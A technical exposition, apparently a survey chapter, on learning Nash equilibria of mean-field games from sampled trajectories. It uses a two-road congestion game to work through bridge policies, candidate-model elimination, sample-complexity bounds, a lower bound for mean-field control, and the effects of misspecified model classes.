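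With more candidates, this approach can become very slow. Suppose there are 20, and each gives x/2 as the chance of being late on A except when x lies inside that candidate's window, a different one of 20 equal intervals between 0 and 1. Any population policy then tests at most one candidate, so a learner that went through the windows in order could spend 19 rounds removing one candidate at a time. Those rounds would be unnecessary, because the even split is an equilibrium of all 20 candidates. At x = 1/2, on the border between two windows, they all give a 0.25 chance of being late on either road.

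The bridge policy uses such agreement. It is approximately an equilibrium of its own central model, so if the true model is close to that central model, the policy is also an approximate equilibrium of the true game, by the local alignment lemma. If the true model is not close, the data rule out the central model and all its neighbors, which make up more than half of the class.

### Constructing the bridge policy

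It is not obvious that a bridge policy exists. One could search for one by starting with any policy π, computing its central model, and taking an equilibrium of that model as the next π. A policy that this procedure leaves unchanged would be a bridge policy. But a small change in π can make a different candidate central, so the procedure may jump back and forth between policies. A model can also have several equilibria, and then the procedure does not determine the next policy. The usual fixed-point theorems do not apply directly, and Huang and colleagues leave their connection to bridge policies as an open problem.

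Instead, they combine the central models of many policies into one artificial model that changes smoothly, and use an equilibrium of that model. They first rewrite each candidate so that its transitions depend on the population policy instead of the density. This is always possible because, within a given model, the policy determines the density at every step. The policy is the more convenient input because it is the same for all candidates, while the density it produces can differ between them.

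The learner then lays a grid over the space of policies, fine enough that every policy is within a small distance ε̄ of a grid policy. The distance ‖π − π̃‖ between two policies is the largest difference between their action probabilities, added up over actions, in any state at any step. For each grid policy π̃, the learner finds the central model. The transitions of the artificial model, the bridge model, are a weighted average:

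P_bridge(· | s, a, π) = Σ w(π, π̃) · P_central(π̃)(· | s, a, π̃) / Σ w(π, π̃),

where both sums run over the grid policies π̃, and the weight is

w(π, π̃) = max(0, 2ε̄ − ‖π − π̃‖).

Only grid policies closer than 2ε̄ receive weight, and closer ones receive more. Rewards are weighted the same way because they may depend on the densities that the central models predict.

In the route game, a policy is the share x, and the distance between x and x̃ is 2|x − x̃|. A coarse grid with x̃ = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 gives ε̄ = 0.1. At x = 0.43, the grid policy 0.4 has weight 0.14 and the grid policy 0.5 has weight 0.06, so the bridge model's prediction is 70% of the central prediction at 0.4 plus 30% of that at 0.5. For the class of three models, the central predictions for being late on A are 0.20 and 0.25, and their weighted average is 0.215, or x/2. The bridge model also predicts x/2 at every other x,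 because at least two models always predict x/2. It is therefore identical to model 1, and its equilibrium is x = 1/2.

#### Why the bridge model has an equilibrium

The bridge model changes continuously with the policy, even where the central model jumps. As π moves away from a grid policy, that grid policy's weight falls gradually to zero. The sum of the weights never reaches zero, because some grid policy is always within ε̄ of π and has weight at least ε̄.

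Continuity is enough for an equilibrium to exist, by much the same fixed-point argument as for an ordinary mean-field game. This equilibrium is the bridge policy.

#### Why overlapping neighborhoods matter

An equilibrium of an artificial model would be worthless if the averaging had mixed incompatible predictions. Suppose the central model had A always on time for x below 1/2 and always late for x above 1/2. No policy would then be an equilibrium of its own central model, since drivers would gain by switching to A when x is below 1/2 and away from A when x is above 1/2. The averaging would still produce an equilibrium near x = 1/2, where both roads are on time three times in four, although neither of the averaged central models would predict that rate for A.

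In a concentrated class, this cannot happen. Take a policy π and a grid policy π̃ close to it. More than half of the candidates are neighbors of the central model at π, and more than half are neighbors of the central model at π̃, so at least one candidate belongs to both groups. With 1,024 candidates, each group has at least 513 members, so they share at least two.

The shared candidate's predictions are close to those of one central model at π and to those of the other at π̃. Its predictions also change only slightly between π and π̃, because the two policies are close and every candidate is Lipschitz continuous. The two central models must therefore make similar predictions, each at its own policy. In the incompatible example, the shared candidate would have to switch from predicting that A is nearly always on time to predicting that A is nearly always late over a tiny change in x, which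 Lipschitz continuity rules out.

Each of these comparisons adds some error. The neighborhoods contribute ε₀ at π and ε₀ at π̃. There is a further cost because the distances are averages over trajectories of different models. Replacing one model's trajectories by another's can add up to H times the distance between the two models. Finally, the grid spacing contributes an error, which the learner can keep below ε₀ by making the grid fine enough. The total distance between the bridge model's transitions and those of the central model at π is at most (H + 3)ε₀. Including the rewards and applying the reasoning of the local alignment lemma, Huang and colleagues show that the Nash gap of the bridge policy in its own central model is at most

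2(1 + L_r H)(H + 4) ε₀.

They want this to be at most ε/4, which is why they choose

ε₀ = ε / (8(1 + L_r H)(H + 4)).

The grid must be extremely fine. If rewards do not depend on the density, the proof uses ε̄ = ε₀ / (2H(H + 1)((1 + L_T)ᴴ − 1)), where L_T bounds how fast transitions change with the density. The class of three models has L_T = 1.5, because A deteriorates so quickly in model 2. For H = 3 and ε = 0.1, ε̄ is then about 0.000005, and the grid needs nearly 200,000 values of x. A game with more states would need a grid over the action probabilities in every state at every step. The construction therefore takes a lot of computation, and Huang and colleagues replaced it in their experiments with a heuristic that takes less. The construction does not need extra trajectories, though, because the learner evaluates the grid policies only in its candidate models.

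### The stopping test

Once the learner has a bridge policy, it has the population play that policy and eliminates candidates as usual. Every survivor is then within ε̃ of the true model, where

ε̃ = ε₀ / 6.

The route game has H = 3, and its rewards do not depend on the density, so L_r = 0. For ε = 0.1, the quantities in the test are as follows.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance between neighbors, ε₀ | ε / (8(1 + L_r H)(H + 4)) | 0.0018 |
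| Largest distance of a survivor from the true model, ε̃ | ε₀ / 6 | 0.0003 |
| Largest Nash gap of the bridge policy in its central model | ε / 4 | 0.025 |
| Largest Nash gap at which the learner stops | 3ε / 4 | 0.075 |

The learner picks a surviving model at random and computes the bridge policy's Nash gap in that model. Since the population's policy is fixed, the learner only has to find the best deviation, which is a one-player problem in a known model. The choice of surviving model does not matter, because all of them are close to the true model under this policy.

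If the gap is at most 0.075, the learner returns the bridge policy. By the local alignment lemma, the policy's gap in the true model can exceed its gap in the survivor by at most 2ε̃, or 0.0006. The gap in the true model is therefore below 0.076, which meets the target of 0.1.

Suppose that the gap is more than 0.075. Then the gap in the true model is more than 0.074, while the gap in the central model is at most 0.025. When L_r = 0, by the lemma, the gaps of one policy in two models differ by at most twice the distance between the models. The central model must therefore be more than 0.024 away from the true model, which is over 13 times ε₀.

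It follows that none of the central model's neighbors can have survived. A surviving neighbor would be within 0.0003 of the true model and within 0.0018 of the central model. These distances are averages over trajectories of different models, so combining them requires multiplying one of them by up to H + 1 = 4. The central model would then be at most 4 × 0.0018 + 0.0003 = 0.0075 from the true model, which contradicts its distance of more than 0.024. The round has therefore eliminated the central model and all its neighbors, and fewer than half of the candidates remain.

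The same calculation works for any horizon and any L_r, because the tolerances shrink to compensate. In their talk, Huang and colleagues explain that if the cluster around the central model survives, the bridge policy is an approximate equilibrium, and otherwise the class has halved.

### Working through the three models

For the class of three models, the learner needs only one round. The class is concentrated, so the learner constructs the bridge policy, x = 1/2. Under this policy, all three models predict that a quarter of the drivers on each road are late, so the distance between any two models is zero and the elimination ends without any trips. Whichever model the learner picks for the test, the gap is zero, so the learner returns x = 1/2 with all three candidates remaining. It never learns what happens on A when the road is crowded or nearly empty, but that information isn't needed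 to determine whether the even split is an equilibrium.

To see the test fail, add a model 4 in which A has a problem at intermediate levels of traffic. The chance of being late on A is

x/2 + max(0, 0.4 − 4|x − 1/2|),

which differs from x/2 only for x between 0.4 and 0.6 and reaches 0.65 at x = 1/2. At every x, at least three of the four models now agree that the chance is x/2. The class is still concentrated, and the bridge policy is still x = 1/2.

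This time the learner has to collect data, because a driver on A is late with probability 0.25 in models 1, 2 and 3 but 0.65 in model 4. If one of the first three models is true, the learner eliminates only model 4. The gap is zero in all three remaining models, so the learner returns the even split and the search ends.

If model 4 is true, the elimination removes the other three. In model 4, drivers are on time with probability 0.35 on A and 0.75 on B, so the half of the drivers on A would each gain 0.4 by switching to B. The Nash gap is 0.2, which is above 0.075, so the learner does not return the policy. In the next round only model 4 is left, and the learner returns its equilibrium, x = 0.42, where the chance of being late is 0.29 on both roads.

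### How many rounds this takes

Each round that does not end the search leaves at most half of the candidates. Starting with 1,024, at most 512 remain after one round, 256 after two, and 1 after ten. In the eleventh, the learner returns the equilibrium of the last candidate. In general, the number of rounds is at most log₂|M| + 1, so doubling the number of candidates raises the limit by only one round. A learner that removed one candidate per round could need 1,023 rounds to reduce 1,024 candidates to one.

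The composition of the list affects which path the learner takes. Suppose that 600 of the 1,024 candidates are nearly identical under every policy, perhaps because the learner divided one parameter's range very finely. These 600 are then neighbors whatever the population plays, so the class is concentrated from the start. The bridge policy is approximately an equilibrium of a central model that has at least 600 neighbors. If the true model is far from that central model, the first round either returns a policy that is good enough or eliminates at least 600 candidates. The guarantee assumes only that the true model is on the list, so it holds even if the true model is not one of the 600.

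All of this depends on the elimination working correctly in every round. It may occasionally remove the true model, and the learner could not tell. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the permitted failure probability δ equally among the rounds. With δ = 0.05 and 11 rounds, each elimination may fail with probability at most 0.0045, which keeps the chance of any failure to at most 0.05. The stricter requirement adds little to the data needed per round, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

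## How many samples the whole procedure needs

The total cost of the search is the number of rounds times the number of trajectories per round. In the main theorem of their 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner returns an ε-approximate equilibrium after at most about

H⁷ · (1 + L_r H)² · dim · log³(|M|/δ) / ε²

trajectories. H is the horizon, L_r bounds how fast rewards change with the density, and dim is the partial eluder dimension of the class, which measures how hard the candidates are to tell apart. The formula omits a constant and some smaller logarithmic factors, so it shows how the cost grows but not how many trajectories to plan for. The number of agents does not appear in it.

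An eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each new input can still reveal a disagreement between two models that nearly agreed on all the earlier ones. For the partial version, the learner first fixes the population's policy. Each candidate predicts its own density and becomes a one-player model, whose only inputs are a state and an action. The partial dimension, dim, is the length of the longest such sequence, taken at the population policy and step that make it largest. With S states and A actions there are only SA inputs, so dim is at most SA, but it can be much smaller. In the route game it is 1, because the candidates disagree only about drivers on route A, and two candidates that agree there agree everywhere. If the learner also had to find out how quickly route B becomes congested, dim would be 2.

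### Where each factor comes from

Within a round, the learner repeats the elimination step until no two remaining candidates differ by more than the tolerance ε̃ under any deviation. Each repetition is one iteration.

The number of iterations is limited because large disagreements cannot go on forever. After T iterations without stopping, the disagreements add up to more than Tε̃. But every remaining candidate has predicted the earlier data well, so two of them can disagree strongly only about inputs unlike the earlier ones, and the dimension limits how many of those exist. The proof shows that the sum is at most about H² · √(dim · T) · log(|M|/δ). A quantity that exceeds Tε̃ can stay below a multiple of √T only while T is small enough, which gives the limit on iterations in this list:

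- The search takes at most log₂|M| + 1 rounds.
- A round takes at most about H⁴ · dim · log²(|M|/δ) / ε̃² iterations.
- An iteration takes 2H trajectories. For each of the H steps, the learner records one trajectory of an agent that conforms and one of an agent that deviates.
- The tolerance is ε̃ = ε / (48(1 + L_r H)(H + 4)), so dividing by ε̃² contributes about H²(1 + L_r H)²/ε².

Multiplying these gives the theorem's bound. Of the seven powers of H, four come from the iterations, one from the trajectories per iteration and two from the tolerance. The four from the iterations come from squaring a factor of H². One H in that factor arises because prediction errors add up over H steps. The other arises because the learner measures disagreement along trajectories that a candidate predicts, but its data come from the true model, and converting between the two adds a factor of about H.

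Parts of this bound look improvable. The algorithm uses only one transition from each trajectory, so a version that used more of them might save a factor of H. The proof also appears to need only one logarithmic factor in the number of iterations, because the underlying lemma puts the logarithm inside the square root. The cubed logarithm in the final bound would then become a squared one.

The constant L_T, which bounds how fast transitions change with the density, affects the bound only through the precision used to measure dim. That precision is exponentially fine in H, but the limit SA on dim holds at any precision. For classes in which the transitions are linear in d known features of the state and action, dim is about d times the logarithm of the precision, so an exponentially fine precision adds only a factor of about H.

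### The factor for density-dependent rewards

The 2024 paper gives the factor for rewards as (1 + L_r H)² in the main text but as (1 + L_r)² in the formal statement in the appendix. The main text is correct, because the tolerance ε̃ has 1 + L_r H in its denominator and dividing by ε̃² therefore produces (1 + L_r H)². The term 1 + L_r H enters the tolerance through the local alignment lemma. With L_r = 1 and H = 20, the correct factor is 441, while the appendix version gives 4.

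In many games the correct factor is smaller than this example suggests. The paper scales rewards so that each step's reward is at most 1/H. If the original rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have Lipschitz constant ℓ with respect to the density, the scaled rewards have L_r = ℓ/H. Then 1 + L_r H equals 1 + ℓ for every horizon, and the bound grows as H⁷. It would grow as H⁹ only if L_r stayed constant as H increased.

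### What "no harder than single-agent learning" means

Huang and colleagues summarize their theorem by saying that learning an equilibrium is no harder than solving log|M| single-agent problems, where "harder" refers to the amount of data needed, not the amount of computation. Only the elimination within a round uses data, and it is a single-agent problem because the population's policy is fixed. With 1,024 candidates, the learner solves at most 11 such problems. The learner can use any single-agent elimination procedure that keeps the true model and leaves only candidates within ε̃ of it. The rest of the argument would therefore still hold for a procedure whose sample requirement depends on a different measure, such as the witness rank of Sun and colleagues.

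However, the learner must solve each one-player problem to within ε̃ rather than ε. In the route game with ε = 0.1, ε̃ is 336 times smaller than ε. The number of trajectories needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so a round may need about 113,000 times as many trajectories as it would with a tolerance of 0.1.

The summary also does not give the size of log|M|. The sample count depends on the cube of log|M|, because the number of rounds contributes one factor and the number of iterations in each round contributes two. For an unrestricted class over ten states, log|M| could be of the order of the 92,378 densities counted earlier, and its cube would then be about 8 × 10¹⁴.

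In the route game, the bound is far larger than the number of samples needed. With four candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 18 million trajectories even if the omitted constant is 1. But if θ = 0.5 and the whole population takes A, about 30 trips are enough to make the likelihood of the true value 80 times that of 0.25 or 0.75, and the first driver to arrive on time rules out θ = 1. The theorem has to cover the worst class of a given size and dimension, so the proof chooses tolerances that work for every such class.

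No matching lower bound shows that this much data is necessary. If neither transitions nor rewards depend on the density, each agent faces a single-agent problem, and an equilibrium is an optimal policy. Learning equilibria in general therefore needs at least as much data as single-agent learning. It is unknown whether it needs more, and in particular whether the extra factor of log|M| for the rounds and the high power of H are unavoidable.

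### Keeping a confidence set instead of halving

The 2023 algorithm of Huang and colleagues keeps a confidence set, which contains every model whose log-likelihood on all the data so far is within log(2|M|KH/δ) of the best, where K is the number of rounds. In each round, the population plays the equilibrium π of a model drawn at random from this set. The learner finds the deviation from π with the largest gain predicted by any model in the set, and this gain is called the optimistic gap of π. It records H trajectories of an agent that conforms to π and H of an agent that makes this deviation, then recomputes the set. The algorithm uses no bridge policies and does not guarantee that the list shrinks by half.

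After K rounds, the learner returns the policy with the smallest optimistic gap. As long as the true model is in the confidence set, a policy's true Nash gap is at most its optimistic gap. The learner could also stop early, once some policy's optimistic gap is at most ε.

Suppose that the true θ in the route game is 0.5 and the learner draws the candidate θ = 0.75, whose equilibrium is x = 2/5. While θ = 0.25 remains a candidate, the optimistic gap is 0.12, achieved by deviating to always taking A. The observed driver therefore takes A, where the candidates' predictions differ. Once the data rule out θ = 0.25, the optimistic gap falls to 0.06, which is small enough for ε = 0.1.

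Searching for the most profitable deviation helps the learner rule out models even when the deviation turns out not to be profitable. The population policy is an equilibrium of the model that the learner drew, so no deviation is profitable in that model. If another model in the set predicts a large gain, the two models must make different predictions for an agent that deviates or for one that conforms, so at least one of them is wrong about trajectories that the learner is about to record. Over K rounds, the optimistic gaps add up to at most a multiple of √K, so the smallest gap is at most a multiple of 1/√K. A number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² is therefore enough to bring the smallest gap down to ε.

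The full bound is 2HK trajectories, with K of order

H² · (1 + L_r H)² · (1 + L_T H)² · (((1 + L_T)ᴴ − 1)/L_T)² · dim′ / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors that include log|M|. The dimension dim′ is an eluder dimension whose inputs are a state, an action and a density. It therefore counts how many different densities the learner may have to try, whereas the partial version fixes a population policy first.

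The exponential term comes from comparing models at the same density. The learner does not observe the density, so it computes each model's likelihood using the density that model predicts. The older dimension instead measures how two models differ at the same density, so the proof must convert one kind of difference into the other and back. Converting from separate densities to a shared one introduces a factor of up to 1 + L_T H. Converting back introduces a factor of up to (1 + L_T)ᴴ⁻ʰ for an error at step h, because errors in the density can grow by a factor of 1 + L_T per step. The 2024 proof needs no conversion because the partial eluder dimension uses each model's own density.

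Contraction by a factor L_Γ < 1 at each step also removes the exponential, because old errors then fade instead of growing.

| | 2023 algorithm | 2024 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Recomputes the confidence set from the full class | Eliminates permanently; each round ends the search or halves the list |
| Population policy | Equilibrium of a random model in the set | A policy that separates the candidates, or a bridge policy |
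| Deviation tried | The most profitable in any model in the set | The one on which two remaining models disagree most |
| Dependence on H and L_T | H³(1 + L_T H)²(((1 + L_T)ᴴ − 1)/L_T)² | H⁷ |
| The same under contraction | H³(1 + L_T H)²(1 + L_T/(1 − L_Γ))² | H⁷ |
| Dimension with S states and A actions | Can be exponential in S | At most SA |

The table leaves out the factor (1 + L_r H)², which both bounds share. For H = 20 and L_T = 0.5, the fourth row gives about 43 trillion for the 2023 algorithm and 1.3 billion for the 2024 one. With contraction and L_Γ = 0.9, the 2023 figure drops to about 35 million, below the 2024 figure. The older bound is also better when transitions hardly depend on the density. As L_T approaches zero, its exponential term approaches H, and the whole expression approaches H⁵. The older bound also appears to depend less on the size of the class, since its proof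 uses log|M| only about once. These comparisons ignore the two dimensions, which can differ enormously.

### Why cooperation can need far more data

In mean-field control, the agents cooperate. The learner looks for the policy π with the highest J(π; π), the return when everyone follows it, and does not check whether a single agent could gain by deviating. In the route game, this policy is also the equilibrium, because the average chance of being on time, 1/2 + x − (θ + 1/2)x², is highest at the equilibrium share x = 1/(1 + 2θ). In general the two policies differ, and learning them requires different amounts of data.

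The 2023 algorithm has a version for control, and its bound is of the same order as the one for equilibria. Huang and colleagues left open whether the two problems actually need similar amounts of data. The 2024 paper answers this with a three-step game in which control is very hard to learn.

All agents start in the same state. Each chooses one of d actions, and action i leads with certainty to state i of the second step, so the population policy can produce any density μ over these d states. From there, every agent moves to a good state with probability

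1/2 + 2ε · max(0, 1 − L_T‖μ − μ*‖₁/(4ε))

and otherwise to a bad one. The good state pays 1, and everything else pays nothing. The learner knows all this except the target density μ*.

With d = 5, L_T = 1 and ε = 0.01, each agent reaches the good state with probability 0.52 if the population density matches the target exactly. The probability falls as the density moves away from the target, and it is exactly 0.50 at a distance of 0.04 or more. Moving 2% of the agents from one state to another is enough to shift the density by 0.04. An ε-optimal policy must have a return of at least 0.51, so the learner has to find the target almost exactly, and it can't infer the target's direction from densities 0.04 or more away.

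Now suppose the possible targets are all densities in which each state's share is a multiple of 5%. With five states there are 10,626 such targets, one for each way to divide twenty 5% portions among the states. Any two targets are at least 0.1 apart, so a density can be within 0.04 of at most one of them, and a population policy can test at most one target.

The lower bound holds even for a learner with a much more powerful simulator than the usual one. For each population policy it submits, this learner receives the exact transition probabilities under that policy for every state and action. If it has missed the target, it sees only 0.50. After 5,300 queries it has tested at most 5,300 targets and can guess one more, so it succeeds for at most 5,301 of the 10,626 targets. If the target is random, it fails slightly more than half the time. A learner that sees only trajectories would also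 need thousands of them per test to distinguish 0.52 from 0.50.

With ten states instead of five, the number of targets rises to about ten million. It grows exponentially with the number of states if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/d. If ε is fixed, the growth is eventually slower, but with 20 portions to distribute it is still polynomial of degree 20, which is hardly more practical.

Finding a Nash equilibrium in the same example requires no data. An agent that deviates can choose a different state at the second step, but its chance of reaching the good state depends only on the density, not on its own state or action. Since one agent does not change the density, J(π̃; π) = J(π; π) for all π̃ and π. Every policy therefore has a Nash gap of zero, whatever the target is, and the learner can return any of them. The policy it returns will usually give each agent 0.50. Although 0.52 is possible,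 no agent can get it by deviating, because no agent can reach the target density alone.

For the 10,626 targets, log|M| is only 9.3, so the example does not depend on a huge log|M|. The partial eluder dimension is 1, because under a fixed population policy all states and actions of the second step have the same transition probabilities. The older dimension is at least 10,625, because if the learner tries the targets one after another, each new density can separate two models that agreed at all the previous ones. A bound that covers both control and equilibria, like the one from 2023, has to be large for this class, since control requires that many experiments.

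An equilibrium is easier to learn than an optimal control policy because the learner can check it without knowing how the game behaves under other population policies. To show that a policy is nearly optimal for control, the learner must rule out a higher return for everyone under any other density, including those it has never tried.

### Results since 2024

As of late 2026, the 2024 bound appears to be the best general one for learning equilibria of mean-field games from trajectories. Later work has mostly made stronger assumptions to get practical algorithms, or studied different kinds of data.

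*Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* (Ocello, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a method that needs no list of candidate models. The method improves a policy through small changes and updates the population's density along the way. The paper proves that it finds an ε-approximate equilibrium after about 1/ε⁶ interactions with the environment. Going from ε = 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this number by a million, whereas it multiplies the elimination bound by 100. The two counts are not directly comparable, because this one counts single steps and the elimination bound counts whole trajectories. The new bound also has no dependence on log|M|, and the method does not need the Nash oracle, the subroutine that solves a fully known model.

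In return, the theorem requires several assumptions that the elimination algorithms do not need. Ocello and colleagues add an entropy bonus to the rewards and assume that repeated updates of the density bring different starting densities closer together, which leaves only one equilibrium. This condition is weaker than ordinary contractivity because the densities may take several updates to get closer. The population must also settle into a stable distribution under any fixed policy. Finally, the learner must be able to restart an agent from a distribution that covers all relevant states and choose the density that the simulator uses at each step.

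The model-free method of Akbaş and colleagues also relies on a simulator and a contraction. At each stage, the learner estimates the value of each action at the current population density, computes a smoothed best reply, and estimates from samples how the population would move under it. The contraction shrinks errors from earlier stages, so they do not accumulate. *Stochastic Semi-Gradient Descent for Learning Mean Field Games with Population-Aware Function Approximation* (2024) extends learning to large state spaces by approximating the population density as well as the policy.

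Without conditions such as contractivity, model-free learning is difficult because the density is hidden. Huang and colleagues noted in 2023 that a learner with only a value function can't work out the density, and so may misjudge what a policy is worth. A learner that adjusts policies directly avoids this problem, but its class of value functions would have to fit every policy it tries, which is a strong requirement. In 2024 they still listed learning from value functions alone as future work.

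The partial eluder dimension is already small for many classes, so the most useful improvement may be a smaller log|M|. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* assumes that the population affects rewards and transitions only through a short list of numbers, and the learner discovers which numbers matter. In its experiment, agents choose among 16 routes for each of 25 pairs of origins and destinations. A full description of the population needs 400 shares, but congestion depends only on the traffic on 56 road segments. With the same number of neural-network parameters, the method predicted rewards better than alternatives that did not fully use this structure. With enough data, it came close to a model that received the true population distribution. It is unknown how many fewer trajectories a learner that chooses its own experiments would need with this method.

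## When the true dynamics are not in the class

The guarantees so far assume realizability, meaning that the true model is one of the candidates. If it is not, the learner can still run the whole procedure, and it will usually end up with a few candidates that agree with each other but may all be wrong.

The likelihood test does not reveal that the true dynamics are missing from the class, because it compares candidates only with each other. In the 2024 algorithm of Huang and colleagues, a candidate survives if its log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the highest. If the learner takes the highest value among the survivors, the best survivor always passes, so the list never becomes empty, however badly every candidate fits. The paper's pseudocode does not specify whether eliminated candidates also count when finding the highest value. If they do, the list could become empty, which would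 expose the problem.

The later steps don't reveal the problem either. Each round still ends the search or halves the list as long as the surviving models make nearly the same predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. The only possible sign of the problem is an elimination step that reaches its iteration limit while the survivors still disagree.

### A true value between two candidates

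Suppose the true θ in the route game is 0.6, but the candidates are still 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Half the drivers take A, and the learner sends the observed driver down A on every trip. That driver is late with probability 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.30.

On average, each trip raises the log-likelihood of θ = 0.5 relative to that of θ = 0.75 by

0.3 · log(0.25/0.375) + 0.7 · log(0.75/0.625) = 0.0060.

With H = 3, δ = 0.05 and up to T = 2,500 comparisons, the 2024 threshold HT|M|/δ is 600,000, and its logarithm is 13.3. The average lead reaches 13.3 after about 2,200 trips.

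| Candidate θ | Predicted chance of being late on A | Average lead of θ = 0.5 per trip | Trips until the lead reaches 13.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.0060 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.076 | 180 |

The learner is then left with θ = 0.5 and returns its equilibrium, x = 1/2. In the true game, drivers are on time with probability 0.70 on A and 0.75 on B, so the Nash gap is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. More data cannot reduce this gap, because θ = 0.5 remains the best-fitting candidate. The gap is within tolerance if ε = 0.1 but too large if ε = 0.01. The learner would return x = 1/2 in both cases, because the gap is zero in the only model it has left.

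The test also becomes less reliable. Over 2,200 trips, the lead of θ = 0.5 over θ = 0.75 has a standard deviation of about 12.6, nearly as large as the lead. A learner that continues until it has dropped one of the two will drop 0.5 in about one run in ten. If 0.5 were the true value, the chance of 0.75 ever getting far enough ahead for the learner to drop 0.5 would be below one in 600,000. Dropping 0.5 does little harm here, because x = 2/5, the equilibrium for θ = 0.75, has a true gap of 0.036.

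### Larger errors from small misfits

A single observation can eliminate a candidate that is nearly right. Suppose that θ is 0.95 and everyone takes A. The candidate θ = 1 predicts that every driver on A is late, but one in twenty is on time. The first punctual driver reduces this candidate's likelihood to zero, and the learner usually ends up with θ = 0.75, which is much further from the truth. The true Nash gap is 0.032 at the equilibrium for θ = 0.75, compared with 0.011 at the equilibrium for θ = 1. A simple remedy is to make every candidate give each outcome at least a small probability, such as 2%.

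*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines this weakness of maximum likelihood for models that generate sequences step by step, such as language models. Standard results guarantee that the best-fitting model converges to the truth if the class contains it. Otherwise, near-zero probabilities can ruin the fit, and even without them the error can grow with sequence length. The elimination test also adds up log-likelihoods over the steps of a game, so a wrong class could do more harm when the horizon is long.

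When the class is wrong, the learner can also return a poor equilibrium even though one candidate fits the data perfectly. Suppose that the true chance of being late on A is x², which no candidate predicts for every x. The candidate θ = 0.5 is exactly right at x = 1/2, and θ = 1 is exactly right at x = 1. If the population plays x = 1, every driver on A is late, and after about 50 trips only θ = 1 is left. The learner then returns that model's equilibrium, x = 1/3. The true chance of being late there is 1/9 on A and 1/3 on B, so the Nash gap is 2/3 × 2/9 = 0.148, which exceeds ε = 0.1.

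If the population had played x = 1/2 instead, the learner would have kept θ = 0.5 and returned x = 1/2. This is the exact equilibrium of the true game, because the chance of being late is then 1/4 on both roads. A wrong model can therefore lead to the right policy if its predictions are accurate under that policy. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies related cases in one-player problems, in which standard algorithms learn the optimal policy even though the class is badly wrong.

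### Checking the fit

To detect a wrong class, the learner has to compare the best survivor with something outside the class. In the route game, it can use the observed frequency of late arrivals. When the true θ is 0.6 and x = 1/2, the survivor θ = 0.5 predicts about 550 late arrivals in 2,200 trips down A, with a standard deviation of about 20. The learner will observe about 660, so the same data that eliminate every other candidate are also strong evidence against θ = 0.5.

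The same check works in longer games. While the population policy is fixed, the density at each step is fixed too, so the learner can estimate an unrestricted table with one distribution over next states for each step, state and action. The table always fits the data at least as well as any candidate. If it fits better by more than random variation would explain, the candidate is wrong. In the example, the table's log-likelihood is higher by about 14 after 2,200 trips. For a correct candidate, twice this difference would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

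A yes-or-no test is of limited use, because with enough data it rejects every candidate that is not exactly right. An estimate of the error is more informative. After 2,200 trips, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of being late runs from about 0.28 to 0.32, so the prediction of 0.25 is off by between 0.03 and 0.07. Two conditions also matter:

- The data must include an agent that deviates, as they do during elimination.
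- The learner must check the policy it is about to return. In the x² example, θ = 1 passes any check at x = 1, and only data collected at x = 1/3 would expose the error.

The learner could also measure the Nash gap of the returned policy without a model, by sending drivers down both roads while the population plays x = 1/2. It would find on-time rates of about 0.70 and 0.75, hence a gap of about 0.025. In a larger game, finding the best deviation this way is a one-player learning problem. The learner would then use the class only to propose policies, and would verify them without it. The 2024 algorithm includes neither check.

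Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, measure players' gains directly in Markov potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from changing strategy. Their algorithm computes an approximate best reply for each player, then plays the game with and without that change to see whether the player gains. If the assumed linear model is off by ν, the algorithm returns an approximate equilibrium with error ε plus a multiple of ν.

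### How much a bounded error can cost

If the learner can bound the error of its final model, it can also bound the Nash gap, because the local alignment lemma applies to any two models, including a true model outside the class. If the final model has θ = 0.5 and the true model has θ = 0.6, the conditional distance at x = 1/2 is 0.1, and the lemma bounds the gap by 0.2. The actual gap is 0.025.

Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, prove a similar result for games with finitely many distinct players, whose interests may partly conflict and partly coincide. The games have no final step, and a reward received t steps from now counts γᵗ as much as one received now, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Suppose that an approximate game's rewards are within e_r of the true ones, and its transition probabilities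 within e_P, for every state and every combination of actions. Then any equilibrium of the approximate game has a true Nash gap of at most

2e_r + 2γ · e_P · span(r) / (1 − γ),

where span(r) is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards in the approximate game. If the players use only an approximate equilibrium of that game, its gap there is added to the bound. The factor of 2 has the same source as in the local alignment lemma.

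This version measures transition errors by the total variation distance, which is half of ‖·‖₁. The theorem itself allows any distance defined as the largest difference in expected value over some set of test functions. One example is the Wasserstein distance, which counts an error as small if the predicted next state is close to the true one. For this distance, the second term becomes

2γ · L · e_P / (1 − γK),

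where L and K bound how fast the approximate game's rewards and transition probabilities change from one state to a nearby one. It requires γK < 1 and equilibrium strategies that do not change too abruptly between nearby states.

The choice of distance matters most when players care about the distant future. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and e_P = 0.01, the total variation bound is 0.18 for γ = 0.9 and 1.98 for γ = 0.99. The second bound is useless because Subramanian and colleagues multiply returns by 1 − γ, so returns can differ by at most 1. With L = 1 and K = 0.5, a Wasserstein error of 0.01 gives a bound of only 0.04 for γ = 0.99. If returns were not scaled, the total variation and Wasserstein bounds would both be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and the transition term for total variation would grow as 1/(1 − γ)².

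A sharper form of the theorem replaces the distance between transition probabilities with the error in the expected value of the next state. An error that only shifts probability between two states that are equally good for a player then adds nothing to the bound.

These results imply only that no player can gain much by deviating from the returned policy. The policy may still be far from any equilibrium of the true game. Its returns may differ from those of every true equilibrium. Subramanian and colleagues could rule this out only for two-player zero-sum games, where each player gets at least the equilibrium value minus the error.

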